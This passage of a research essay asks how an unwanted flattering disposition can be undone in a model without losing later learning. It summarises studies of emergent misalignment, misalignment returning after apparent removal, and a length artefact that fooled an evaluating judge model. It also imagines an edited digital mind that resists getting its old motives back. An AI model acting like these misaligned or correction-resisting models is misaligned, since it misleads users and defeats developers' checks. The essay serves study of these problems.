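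The comparisons so far are between different facts within one model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead built six models that kept biology separate from other subjects to different degrees. Each had 254 million weights and was trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up about 3.7% of the text.

The researchers trained six models, reserving one attention head out of 32 and 64 feed-forward units out of 4,096 for biology in every block of layers. For 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, depending on the model, biology articles changed only the reserved weights. During this time, the researchers also switched off the reserved part for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network would learn to work without it. Biology and the other subjects became more distinct in the models'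 internal activity as this share of training rose, with the biggest increase between 40 and 60%.

Wybitul and colleagues then used three standard methods to try to make every model forget biology. They compared the damage to other subjects once each method had raised the error on biology by the same amount. With two of the methods, the damage was about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. With the third, it was about three quarters as large, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

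So how much a removal damages the rest of the model depends partly on how the developer originally trained it. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training could have changed more than separation. It also relied on labels marking which articles are about biology. Nobody could label the flattering parts of January's data so neatly, but a developer could at least direct all the warmth training to a reserved part of the network, much as it would with an adapter.

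### Stages that don't add up

The effect of a training stage can depend on the stages before it, even when each stage has its own purpose. In *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents*, Kakimoto and Yanagisawa (2026) trained a model to connect pictures with Japanese text, then to reason through maths problems, then to answer financial questions. They also trained a version that skipped the maths stage.

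| Model | School maths | Japanese finance |
|---|---|---|
| After pictures and text | 64.3% | 53.5% |
| After maths as well | 73.8% | 31.6% |
| After all three | 71.6% | 49.6% |
| Pictures and text, then finance | 59.6% | 56.2% |

The rows correspond to θ0, θD, θDK and θK, if the maths phase is the change to undo. The finance phase raised the finance test score by 18.0 points after maths but only 2.7 points without it, because most of the gain after maths was recovery of what the maths phase had lost. If the effects of the phases simply added up, undoing the 21.9-point loss from maths would bring the final model to 71.5% on finance, but the model that never had the maths phase scored 56.2%.

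That sum uses test scores, so subtracting weights could turn out better or worse than the sum implies. Kakimoto and Yanagisawa conclude that the phases' contributions can't be decomposed. Some of their evidence is weak, because the table comes from single runs and they didn't repeat the version without maths. Another of their results, on detecting fraud, was not confirmed when they averaged several runs.

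An early training stage can also affect how widely a model applies what it learns later. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned models twice, first with no system prompt and then under a particular one. The first stage made what the models learned in the second more likely to appear under other prompts. It also brought the internal representation of the second stage's persona closer to that of the default persona. If January's warmth training does this, a habit the model learned in April from one company's customer-service prompt might appear under every prompt in July, instead of only that company's. Subtracting the warmth wouldn't confine the habit to that company's prompt again.

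### When the later material produces the character

Narrow training alone can also create a broad disposition. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

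The educational version matters most for rollback. It also taught the models to write insecure code, but without making them misaligned, so that skill can't be the cause of the misalignment. A likelier cause is what the data implied about the writer. Slipping a security hole into code that a user will rely on suggests carelessness or malice, but writing the same code for a class doesn't.

Betley and colleagues also reported in 2025 that training on narrow facts can shift a model's whole persona. To see how this might happen, suppose a developer trains a model to give drug doses in grains and drams. The conversions are all correct, but most text that uses those units is very old, so training can fit the data by making the model write like a Victorian doctor. The model might then recommend bed rest for hysteria, even though no training example taught it to.

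Ordinary adjustments to training may not prevent such spreading. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how much of a persona models showed inside and outside the subject they were trained on. For each pair of subjects, the relation was nearly linear after a standard transformation of the percentages, with roughly the same slope across model families, sizes and common training settings. Gentler training would therefore reduce the persona both inside and outside the subject. Training only the last three layers could break this relation and confine the learning to its subject. But those models were learning a behavior, such as giving unsafe advice, and three layers might not be enough to store five months of medical knowledge.

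The material the developer wants to keep may itself have produced the disposition. If the cause was the framing, as with the insecure code, the developer can present the same content differently and retrain. For example, the chemistry tutor could learn chemical reactions from a textbook instead of from transcripts full of praise. Retraining can also help identify the cause. If a copy of θ0 learns the same facts from a neutral source and still acquires the disposition, the facts themselves are probably responsible.

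In that case there may be nothing to undo. A model trained on five months of accident reports might become more cautious, and so would θK, which by definition learns the same later things. Reversing that caution would leave a model that can explain how each accident happened but still recommends the procedure that caused it. If the model reasons at all well, it may become cautious again the next time somebody asks about the risks.

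### Knowledge that is partly a disposition

A model can know the boiling point of ethanol whatever its disposition. One way to recognise such facts is to imagine writing them down for a model with the opposite disposition and ask whether reading the note would teach it everything. A rude model could learn the boiling point this way. Drug names, spelling rules and the contents of a programming library also pass this test, and most of the experiments measured these.

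Other knowledge is harder to separate from dispositions. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued that knowing how to do something consists in being disposed to do it well, not in having a stock of facts. For example, a good tutor knows when a student is about to give up. Part of this would fit in a note (short answers are a warning sign), but the tutor also has to be inclined to look for the sign while explaining something else, and to slow down on seeing it. If an edit removed that inclination from a model, it could still pass a written exam on tutoring.

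Trust also combines knowledge with a disposition. A model that has worked with a colleague for months may have a record that 19 of her 20 reports were right. This record is knowledge, which a model can hold whatever its character. Trusting her is a disposition to act on her next report without checking it, and it may draw on the same readiness to agree that makes the model flatter people. An edit against flattery could therefore remove the trust but keep the record. The model could then rebuild the trust from the record if it still responds to evidence, but Ma and colleagues' results show that this ability is also at risk.

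A sense of what matters is even harder to write down. An experienced nurse and a student can know the same facts about a patient, but only the nurse sees that the most important one is that he has stopped complaining. Much of her knowledge is in what she notices first. A model trained in January to please might learn to notice signs of disappointment before anything else. Five months of medical conversations would then teach it correct facts, but it would still rank them by what upsets patients because of the January training.

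For this kind of knowledge, preserving θDK's score is the wrong goal. θK, which never had the warmth training, might learn from the same tutoring sessions to give a struggling student an easier problem, whereas the warm model learned to offer praise. If graders had written the tutoring test with the warm model in mind, θK would lose marks without being a worse tutor. If the edited model's score falls, a developer has to work out whether the edit damaged the skill or only removed the January model's way of using it.

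## Testing whether the disposition is gone or only hidden

If the July model stops praising bad essays after an edit, the edit may have removed the flattery from the weights or only suppressed it. We can't tell which by testing the model's answers.

If the edited model praises none of 300 bad essays, its true rate of praise could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The trait may also appear in situations the test doesn't cover. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, and it then gave harmful answers to harmless questions. StrongREJECT, a standard test made up of harmful requests, showed no strong sign of the change.

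Even a test of every possible prompt wouldn't show whether the disposition is gone or only hidden, because networks with different weights can give identical answers. Imagine a network with two weights, a and b, that praises bad essays with strength a × b. The first weight sets how well the network detects that a user hopes for praise, and the second sets how strongly it then responds with praise. The warmth training leaves both at 1, and an edit then sets b to 0. In a second network, which never had the warmth training, a is 0.1 and b is 0. Neither network ever praises a bad essay. But after two steps of gradient descent towards a praise strength of 1 (with error ½(1 − ab)² and a learning rate of 0.5), the edited network reaches 0.84 and the other only 0.01.

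### Relearning speed

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his memory for lists of nonsense syllables by how much less time he needed to learn them again. This could reveal some memory of a list even when he couldn't recite it. A developer can test an edited model in a similar way:

1. Copy the edited model and a reference model that never had the disposition, ideally θK.
2. Train both copies briefly on the same flattering examples, in the same order and with the same settings.
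3. Every few steps, measure flattery on prompts that aren't in the training examples.
4. Repeat with the examples in several different orders, and compare how many steps each copy needs to reach a chosen level, such as praising half of all bad essays.

If the edited model relearns flattery much sooner, some of the flattery was probably still in its weights. Wang and colleagues' robot showed similarly fast relearning with the drawer skill.

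A developer without θK could use θ0 as the reference, but five months of later training may have made any new manner easier or harder to learn. Teaching both copies an unrelated manner, such as gloominess, would help check for this. If the edited model also becomes gloomy faster than θ0, it may just be easier to train. A slow return doesn't prove that the disposition was removed either, because an edit can damage a model so that it learns everything more slowly.

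### A realignment that looked almost immediate

In their main experiment, which resembles a relearning test, Rao and colleagues trained a bad disposition into Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained it out and then tried to train it in again. The disposition was emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and trained adapters on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. They also ran the sequence safe, risky, safe. At regular intervals they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them.

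Training on risky answers soon made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples then reversed most of the change, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. The safe training seemed to have removed the disposition and made the model immune to relearning it.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky training could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

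It is unclear why length mattered so much. The model may have learned to write long, careful answers, which the judge then scored as aligned. Training against flattery could easily have the same problem, since honest criticism of an essay usually takes more words than "This is wonderful". A developer who trains on honest criticism should make it about as long as the flattering replies, and should also match the lengths of the examples in any relearning test.

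The experiment showed that the misalignment could return. Because the two rounds were the same length, it didn't establish whether the second worked faster than the first, so the safe training could have either removed the misalignment or hidden it.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of misalignment in the weights. Earlier work had reported that an adapter's weights turn sharply in a new direction when misalignment emerges. Rao and colleagues found one sharp turn, around step 200 of the first risky round, but it didn't match the misalignment scores. In later rounds the direction fluctuated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A developer therefore can't rely on the path of the weights to show when a disposition has gone.

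### Traces in the output probabilities

A reply that a language model never gives in practice can still have an unusually high probability. To use this, a developer could write a flattering reply and an honest one of the same length for each of 200 bad essays, then calculate

m = log p(flattering reply) − log p(honest reply)

The edited model and θK might both answer honestly every time, but with an average m of −3 for the edited model and −12 for θK. Relative to the honest reply, the flattering one would then be about 8,000 times as likely in the edited model as in θK, which would mean the edit had not fully removed the disposition. O'Neill and colleagues found similar traces of facts their model could no longer recall. The result depends on the exact wording of the replies, so the developer should try several versions.

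Output probabilities can also show that an apparently lost ability is still there. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about pictures, on one task after another. After each task, they measured its average score on eight other benchmarks, including tests of reading charts and documents. When they trained all the weights, learning to count objects lowered this average from 0.76 to 0.63. The next task, answering questions about medical images, had little in common with the benchmarks, yet the average rose to 0.74.

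This seems to be because counting had given the model a habit of answering with numbers. Versions in which Zhu and colleagues had trained only the language part described a picture of knitted boots by saying there were two of them, though they still recognised the boots and their colours. To measure the habit, the researchers had the model caption 100 pictures and recorded the probability of the most likely number at each word. This probability rose as the benchmark scores fell (rank correlation −0.84) and dropped again after the medical training.

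Recovery was incomplete, perhaps because the medical questions introduced a bias of their own. Some of the recovery could be new learning, since both the medical task and the benchmarks involve answering questions about images. But the scores also rebounded when the task after counting was naming birds.

So if an edit against flattery lowers the model's score on medicine it learned later, the model may still have the knowledge but answer in a style that fails the exam. The flattery may likewise be only hidden. If the edit mostly biases the model towards curt replies, the next month's training on friendlier text could undo it, even if that text contains no flattery.

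### Edits that ordinary training changes

A developer also needs to know how well an edit survives later training on unrelated material. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this on single facts in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* They used knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights directly to replace one fact with another, and then fine-tuned the edited models on reasoning questions. They tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training methods.

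The results varied widely. In Llama 2, the success rate of 1,000 edits made with the AlphaEdit method fell from 93% to 50% after fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter. In GPT-J, an older open model, the success rate of 1,000 edits made with another method, MEMIT, stayed at about 99% after full fine-tuning. In the worst case for GPT-J, adapter training undid 25.27% of the successful edits among 10,000 made with AlphaEdit. Edits to common words such as "English" tended to last, while edits to rare words tended to disappear.

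When an edit disappeared, the old fact didn't always come back. For example, the researchers had changed the model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, replacing Paris with Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. A flattery edit could likewise give way to a manner that belongs to neither θDK nor θK.

Some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. One was meant to make the model give English instead of French as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. The model output "United States" after the edit and "English" after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits had been blocking this one and that fine-tuning erased them.

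Freezing the edited layers didn't protect the edits. With 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, the success rate was 96% before fine-tuning and 98% after fine-tuning every layer. After fine-tuning only the layers that the edits hadn't touched, it was 72%. The researchers' explanation is that training fewer layers changes each of them more, which disrupts facts that depend on many layers working together. A developer who has edited out flattery therefore can't rely on freezing the edited weights to keep it out.

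### Features that carry a disposition

Another way to look for a hidden disposition is to compare the internal activity of two models. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as religious text.

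Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used such features to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the original model with a misaligned copy and listed the features whose activity had changed most. To find out which ones affected behaviour, they strengthened each feature in the original model to see whether misalignment appeared, and reversed it in the misaligned copy to see whether it faded. They kept 20 features, all in layer 20 of 32. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice with an extra penalty. For the features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

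λ · Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is a feature's activity in the model during training and z₀ its activity in the original. Features that fall with misalignment get the reverse.

After ordinary fine-tuning on the bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated test prompts. The strongest penalty cut this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. With the layers after layer 20 frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. The model still learned to give the bad financial advice. A moderate penalty on the same 20 features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects.

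These results came from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- The 20 features might have changed their meaning. This seems unlikely, because the autoencoder still described the layer's activity well.
- Later layers might have learned to get round the block. But misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen.
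- The misalignment might have moved to other features in layer 20 or before it. When the researchers replaced the layer's activity with the original model's as it wrote each answer, misalignment disappeared. They also found new features in that layer that could produce it, and blocking those as well kept misalignment lower.

The evidence favours the third explanation. A developer who checked only the original 20 features could therefore have declared the model clean after the misalignment had returned. However, the extra training used the same bad advice, which kept pushing the model towards misalignment, so the experiment doesn't show that a blocked disposition returns during harmless training.

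### MNEME

Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew which behaviour they were looking for. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, built a tool, MNEME, for finding side effects that nobody has predicted. It doesn't need the fine-tuning data:

1. Run the models from before and after the change on about 200 million tokens of general text, and record the activity of one layer in each.
2. Train a single network to describe both sets of activity with one shared list of about 100,000 features.
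3. Estimate how strongly each feature contributes in each model, which shows whether the change amplified or weakened it.
4. Have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most.
5. Sort the descriptions into categories and compare these with the side effects that ordinary tests find.

Kassem and colleagues compared MNEME's accuracy with that of GPT-4o, which guessed the side effects from the subject of the training:

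| Change to the model | Side effects to find | MNEME | GPT-4o's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting weapons knowledge (three models) | subjects that got worse | 92–98% | much lower |
| Writing insecure code | subjects that got worse | 92.2% | 46.2% |
| Writing insecure code | misaligned behaviour | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten examples of total obedience | harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 94.1% |

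The paper's introduction gives 50% for misaligned behaviour instead of 68.2%. The 92.2% for insecure code is also less impressive than it looks, because MNEME found only 63% of the subjects that had got worse.

For misaligned behaviour, precision was 100% and accuracy equalled the share of real cases found. A test containing only real cases would give exactly this pattern, so the precision figure probably doesn't measure false alarms. False alarms matter because a developer wants to know whether a feature labelled "excessive praise" is really left over from January. Kassem and colleagues also acknowledge that MNEME finds correlations, that the machine-written descriptions can be wrong, and that general text may miss the effects of narrow training.

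Comparing the edited model with θ0 would show everything it learned from February to June, along with any remaining flattery. Comparing it with θK would mainly show any remaining flattery and any damage from the edit.

### Imprint Reader

Testing would be simpler if a model could describe what a given weight change had taught. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *IMPRINT READER*, tried to train such a model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B, each on one fact or behaviour, and saved the weight changes. They then added these changes, one at a time, to another copy of Qwen3-14B, the Reader, and trained it to describe what each change had taught. The prompt asked only for a summary of what was new, with no hint about the subject. An eighth of the training cases had no weight change and another eighth had random noise, so that the Reader would learn to report when there was nothing to describe.

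The Reader's Pass@100 on new weight changes was 2% for facts and 16% for behaviours. (Pass@100 conventionally counts a success if any of 100 attempts is right.) A developer with 100 descriptions of an unknown change would also have no easy way to pick out the right one. The Reader does extract some information, though, because it gave each token of the correct description about 13% more probability with the matching weight change attached than with a different change of the same kind.

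This suggests a more promising use when the developer already suspects flattery. The Reader could score how well the description "flatters users" fits the total weight change from θ0 to the edited model, and the developer could compare this with the score for θK. Nobody has tested this, and a change built up over five months would be very different from the single facts and behaviours the Reader has been applied to.

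### A protocol for a reverted model

The developer should write the tests and set the pass marks before making the edit, and choose the edit's strength using prompts that aren't in the final test. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, blocking looked better on the prompts they had used to choose the features than on new ones. The tests also need to be large enough. If θK praises 14% of bad essays, the developer needs about 600 essays for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%.

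| Part | Check | Compare with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | flattery on new prompts, across subjects, languages and system prompts | θK, or θ0 as a rough guide | clearly more flattery, or clearly less |
| Disposition | probability of flattering replies, with lengths matched | θK or θ0 | flattering replies still unusually likely |
| Knowledge | later facts in new wording, and tasks that use them | θDK, or θK where available | lower scores |
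| Control tasks | unrelated skills, accepting valid corrections, persisting with long jobs | θDK and θ0 | lower scores on any one task |
| All three | the same checks after further training on ordinary text without flattery | θK or θ0 after the same training | flattery returns, or scores fall |
| Disposition | relearning speed, with an unrelated manner as a control | θK or θ0 | flattery returns faster, but the unrelated manner doesn't |
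| Disposition | internal features, including a test of whether they cause flattery | θK | features that still produce flattery |

The first four checks need no training, so the developer can run them on every candidate edit. The two that involve training need temporary copies of the model. The developer should delete these copies afterwards because the relearning test deliberately produces a model that flatters users.

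If the knowledge score falls, the developer can briefly train a temporary copy of the model on varied material that doesn't contain the missing facts. If the score recovers, the edit probably hid the knowledge, and a gentler edit might avoid this. If the score stays low, the facts may be gone, and the developer will probably have to retrain the model on them.

A model that fails only the relearning test may still be fit for use, but its developer should assume that the flattery remains in the weights and repeat the disposition checks after every later round of training.

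## What memory-preserving rollback would require in a digital mind

Suppose a digital mind works as a translator. One January it edits its own motives, making itself more ambitious and less moved by other people's troubles. Over the following year it learns Portuguese and contract law, wins a promotion and befriends a colleague, Rosa. In May an old friend, Tom, asks for help through a bad week, and the mind turns him down because it has a bid to finish. The next January it asks for its old motives back, but wants to keep its memories of the year.

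Here θ0 is the mind before the edit, θD the mind just after it, and θDK the mind making the request. The counterfactual target θK, a copy that had lived through the year unedited, is harder to apply because it would remember a different year. With its old motives it would probably have helped Tom, and it might never have met Rosa. The mind wants its old motives together with memories of what it did under the new ones, so technicians would have to compare the result with θ0 for the motives and with θDK for the memories. θ0 is only a rough guide to the motives, as it was to flattery.

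### Four kinds of memory

"The year's memories" covers several things:

- Facts, such as the Portuguese for "lease".
- Skills, such as translating a contract quickly.
- Episodes, such as the afternoon in May when Tom's message arrived.
- Reasons and attachments, such as why the bid seemed more important than Tom, and the mind's fondness for Rosa.

Experiments on editing networks have mostly tested facts and skills. For example, Rezaei and colleagues asked their models about fictional authors, and Wang and colleagues had a robot open drawers. Deng's work came closest to testing memory of episodes, with adapters that recalled what invented people had mentioned in conversation. But those were facts about somebody's history, and Deng wasn't trying to undo a disposition. None of the experiments tested whether a model keeps its reasons for a past choice, or an attachment to someone, after an edit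 to its motives.

Episodic memory would need a different test from a factual quiz, because a mind that is good with language could invent plausible memories. A technician could ask about the order of events, details that no written record contains, and events that never happened. A mind that had only read a summary of its experiences should do badly on the unrecorded details.

θDK lacks memories of some of the year's events too. If the ambitious mind spent a meeting working out who would award the bid, it may not have noticed that Rosa was upset. Restoring its old motives would make it care whether Rosa was upset, but wouldn't give it a memory it never formed.

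### Remembering reasons that no longer persuade

The restored mind could remember everything about its refusal to help Tom and still find the refusal baffling. A simple model of the choice shows why. Say the bid was worth 6 to the mind's career and the help was worth 5 to Tom, and the mind multiplied each number by how much it cared about that kind of thing. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Weight on career | Weight on others | Bid | Tom |
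|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited motives | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Old motives | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

A perfect rollback would keep the 6 and the 5, the decision, and the memory that the bid had felt far more important. It would change only the weights on career and others. If the restored mind reconsidered the choice, it would reach the opposite answer. It would know its reasons in May as facts about its past, much as a former smoker can remember badly wanting a cigarette without wanting one now.

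No technique could also preserve the force of those reasons, because a mind that found them as compelling as it did in May would still have its motives from May. A rollback therefore can't fully preserve this kind of memory and fully revert the motives.

It is less clear whether the mind's attachments would survive a return to its old motives. If it likes Rosa because she is funny and once covered for it, the attachment could last, but if it likes her because it admires her drive, the attachment might fade. The technicians could get some idea in advance by showing a copy of θ0 the records of the year and asking what it thinks of her, although the copy would only have read about Rosa and not worked with her.

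Conclusions that the mind reached under its edited motives could also cause trouble. Suppose it decided in May that Tom exaggerates his problems, which gave it an excuse not to help him. It now holds this as an ordinary belief, so a rollback that preserves beliefs would preserve it, and the restored mind might keep refusing to help him because of it. Someone would have to review the judgements the mind made about people that year.

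### All learning in one set of weights

The mind might learn as a language model does in fine-tuning, with every experience changing the same weights that hold its motives. If the technicians had saved the weights from before and after the January change (θ0 and θD), they could subtract that change, θD − θ0, from the current weights, θDK. If they had saved only θ0, they could average it with θDK.

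Plain subtraction is poorly suited to ambition. Ambition affected most of what the mind did all year, so later learning has probably altered the January change a good deal. The memories are also at risk. Researchers usually train a fact into a model over many steps, but the mind lived through that afternoon in May only once. If the weights hold only a faint trace of it, an edit that leaves Portuguese intact could still erase it, though nobody has measured this.

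The technicians could instead restore θ0 and teach it about the year from a detailed log. Training θ0 to produce the actions in the log would teach it to turn Tom down. Training it to answer questions about those actions would be safer, though it could still pick up some ambition through subliminal learning if θDK had written the answers. Either way, the mind would have learned about its year from an account.

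The technicians could also keep θDK and use θ0 as its teacher, as Thinking Machines did to restore instruction-following. They would present θ0 with situations unrelated to the year, record how it acts, and train θDK to act the same way. This looks like the most promising method for this design because the memories are already in place. But the training might only hide the ambition, and it could still disturb the fainter memories.

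### Motives and knowledge in separate modules

If a digital mind kept its motives in one module and everything it learned in another, technicians could replace the edited motive module with the old one. They would need a copy saved before the edit.

The swap would be exact, but the mind might not work as well afterwards, because its knowledge module would have adjusted over a year to the module that made the mind ambitious, as adapters trained together do. The knowledge module might also encode some of that ambition. Pletenev and colleagues trained adapters only on facts, and their model still stopped saying when it didn't know an answer.

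One possible precaution is to put the old motive module back at intervals throughout the year, for a small part of the mind's training, so that its knowledge doesn't come to rely on the new module. Wybitul and colleagues did something similar when they switched off their biology weights for a tenth of the non-biology articles. It is unknown whether this would work for motives, or whether a motive as general as ambition would stay in one module.

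### Fixed weights and a written memory

After the January edit, the mind might keep its weights fixed and record what happens to it in notes that it searches when needed. The technicians could then reload θ0 and give it the notes, provided they had saved θ0, the notes and the program that searches the notes.

Today's chatbots come closest to this design. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the value of keeping old AI models, points out that the weights hold most of a model's psychology. What a model learns in conversation exists only in temporary activity or in memory outside the weights, whereas in people, experience changes the connections between brain cells. Saving such a model's weights therefore preserves its motives without its memories of the past year, and saving its notes preserves only those memories.

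How well facts and episodes survived would depend on how well the notes recorded them. The mind would have gained few new skills in the first place, other than those it could learn from written instructions. The notes could also bring back the ambition. An entry that reads "bids come before personal messages" is an instruction as well as a memory, and θ0 might follow it. A reviewer could easily find that entry, but would have more trouble noticing that a year of notes hardly mentions anyone's feelings.

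Whether reading notes is as good as remembering may depend on what the mind is used to. Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot, Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a backup made five months earlier. Her companion tells her what happened in between, but she doesn't remember it and has to retake her knitting course. Shriya normally remembers things directly, so only hearing about those months is a clear loss. A mind that has always relied on notes would recall the year after its edit the same way it recalls the year before.

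### An emulated brain

A brain emulation simulates a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so what follows is conjecture. Since a brain's connections store both memories and habits, an emulation would probably be most like a mind with all its learning in one set of weights. Technicians would need to have saved its full state just before and just after the edit.

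The January edit might have changed one general setting, such as how strongly the simulated brain responds to success. The technicians could easily change it back, but the mind would keep any habits it had formed under the other setting. If the edit had changed millions of connections, the technicians could try subtracting those changes. But brains grow new connections and lose old ones, so after a year some of the edited connections might no longer exist, and the new ones would have no earlier values to return to. The evidence for subtraction and averaging comes from artificial networks trained by gradient descent and may not carry over to brains.

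Replay runs into trouble when the old emulation would act differently from the edited one. The technicians could restart the old emulation and feed it a recording of everything the edited one saw and heard. But when Tom's message arrived, the old emulation would start writing a reply while the recording still showed the bid. To make its actions match the recording, the technicians would have to force it to act as the edited one had, and it might then remember the year as something that happened to it against its will.

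### What to save, and when to decide

The mind in this example asks for its old motives back, but many edited minds might not. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that people who change their motives may fail to foresee the drawbacks and then be unwilling to go back, because the new motives give them reason not to. An ambitious mind, for example, might see the return of its old sympathy as a threat to its career. As one safeguard, they suggest having an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a later change, then approve or veto it. For the translator, this would mean running θ0 after a year and showing it what θDK had done. The mind would have to arrange this before the edit.

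Bostrom and Shulman also recommend storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced current AI systems later. Ideally, developers would save the full state of every running copy when it ends. If that costs too much, they could keep the trained model, its training data, the random seeds, and other inputs such as users' keystrokes, so that the final state could be recreated exactly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that spending about 0.1% of a system's running budget on storage may be reasonable.

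In the translator's case, these materials would recreate θDK, including the ambition. They would help with a reversion only if they also included θ0. The technicians would then have both the old motives and a complete record of the year, which is more than developers usually have when they edit a language model.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models it uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it isn't committing to keep every retired model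 available.

The promise covers the weights of finished models. Anthropic doesn't undertake to keep the intermediate checkpoints or the training data, so if a disposition entered a model during its final training, the preserved weights would contain it and there might be no θ0 to restore. *Model weight preservation* also doubts that keeping a model's weights would by itself keep a mind alive, comparing it to keeping a dead person's DNA. (The essay concedes that weights, unlike DNA, do encode a psychology.)

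### Which connections a rollback restores

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) counted three direct psychological links between stages of a person's life: between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. He called these direct links *connectedness* and a chain of them *continuity*. A man of eighty may remember nothing from when he was six, but he can still be continuous with that boy through the years between.

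On this account, a rollback restores some links and cuts others:

| | Links to the mind before the edit | Links to the year since |
|---|---|---|
| No rollback | memories, and traits that the edit left alone | memories, intentions and character |
| Full rollback | memories, intentions and character | none |
| Memory-preserving rollback | memories, character, perhaps some old intentions | memories, traits that the edit left alone, some intentions |

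Intentions are the hardest to classify. Suppose that in November the mind decided to pursue its manager's job and also promised to teach Rosa Portuguese. After the rollback it remembers both. It will probably stop pursuing the job, which it no longer wants, but it may well keep the promise. Losing too many intentions at once would be serious. Parfit (1982) argued that a person who had lost every psychological link to their past, including memory, would be incapable of planning, action or thought. A restored mind with a year of half-finished projects would need time to decide which ones it still cared about.

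The method of reversion also affects the links. If the technicians edit θDK, the memories derive from the experiences in the ordinary way. If they restore θ0 and teach it what happened during the year, the memories come from a log. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, explains that Parfit's later view counts connectedness and continuity "with any cause", so memories taught from a log could qualify. An account that required memories to have their usual cause would probably exclude them.

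### Whether people care more about morals or memory

Parfit's three kinds of link don't come with a rate of exchange between a memory and a trait. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, investigated how ordinary people weigh them, in five online studies of Americans. Four of the studies compared moral traits with memory:

| Imagined change | Participants | Scale | Moral traits | Memory |
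|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brain transplant removes one faculty | 148 | 1 (still the same man) to 7 (not) | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| A pill removes one trait | 209 | 0 to 100% changed | 60.7 | 39.2 |
| A soul moves to a new body | 318 | 1 (trait stays behind) to 7 (trait moves too) | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| A friend has changed over 40 years | 79 | 0 to 100% effect on true self | 62.3 | 36.1 |

In the transplant study, a patient with no mental change after the operation scored 2.3. In the remaining study, 118 people chose which of two traits would be more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose every moral trait more often than any non-moral trait. They chose compassion in 78% of its pairings and ambition in 33%, so the translator's loss of sympathy would probably matter more to them than its gain in ambition.

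The pill study also asked how much losing different kinds of memory would change someone. People put the change at 65.5% for traumatic memories and 53.4% for cherished memories of time with parents, compared with 44.5% for knowledge of maths, 29.5% for playing the piano and 20.4% for riding a bicycle. Memories of commuting scored only 21.7%. Researchers have mostly tested facts and skills in neural networks, but people tie their identity more closely to some personal memories that those tests leave out.

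Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real changes by surveying 248 people, mostly spouses, who knew someone with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, while ALS mainly affects movement. Participants rated how far the patient's traits and abilities had changed and whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed and those with ALS the least, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

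Across all the patients, moral change was by far the strongest predictor of a change in perceived identity, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. A coefficient of 1 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in moral change predicted an equal rise, in standard deviations, in perceived identity change. The coefficient for memory loss was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients, it was 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral change. The 0.28 wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was small enough that memory loss could still have had a moderate effect. The same person rated the patient's morals and identity, so a general feeling of estrangement could have influenced both answers.

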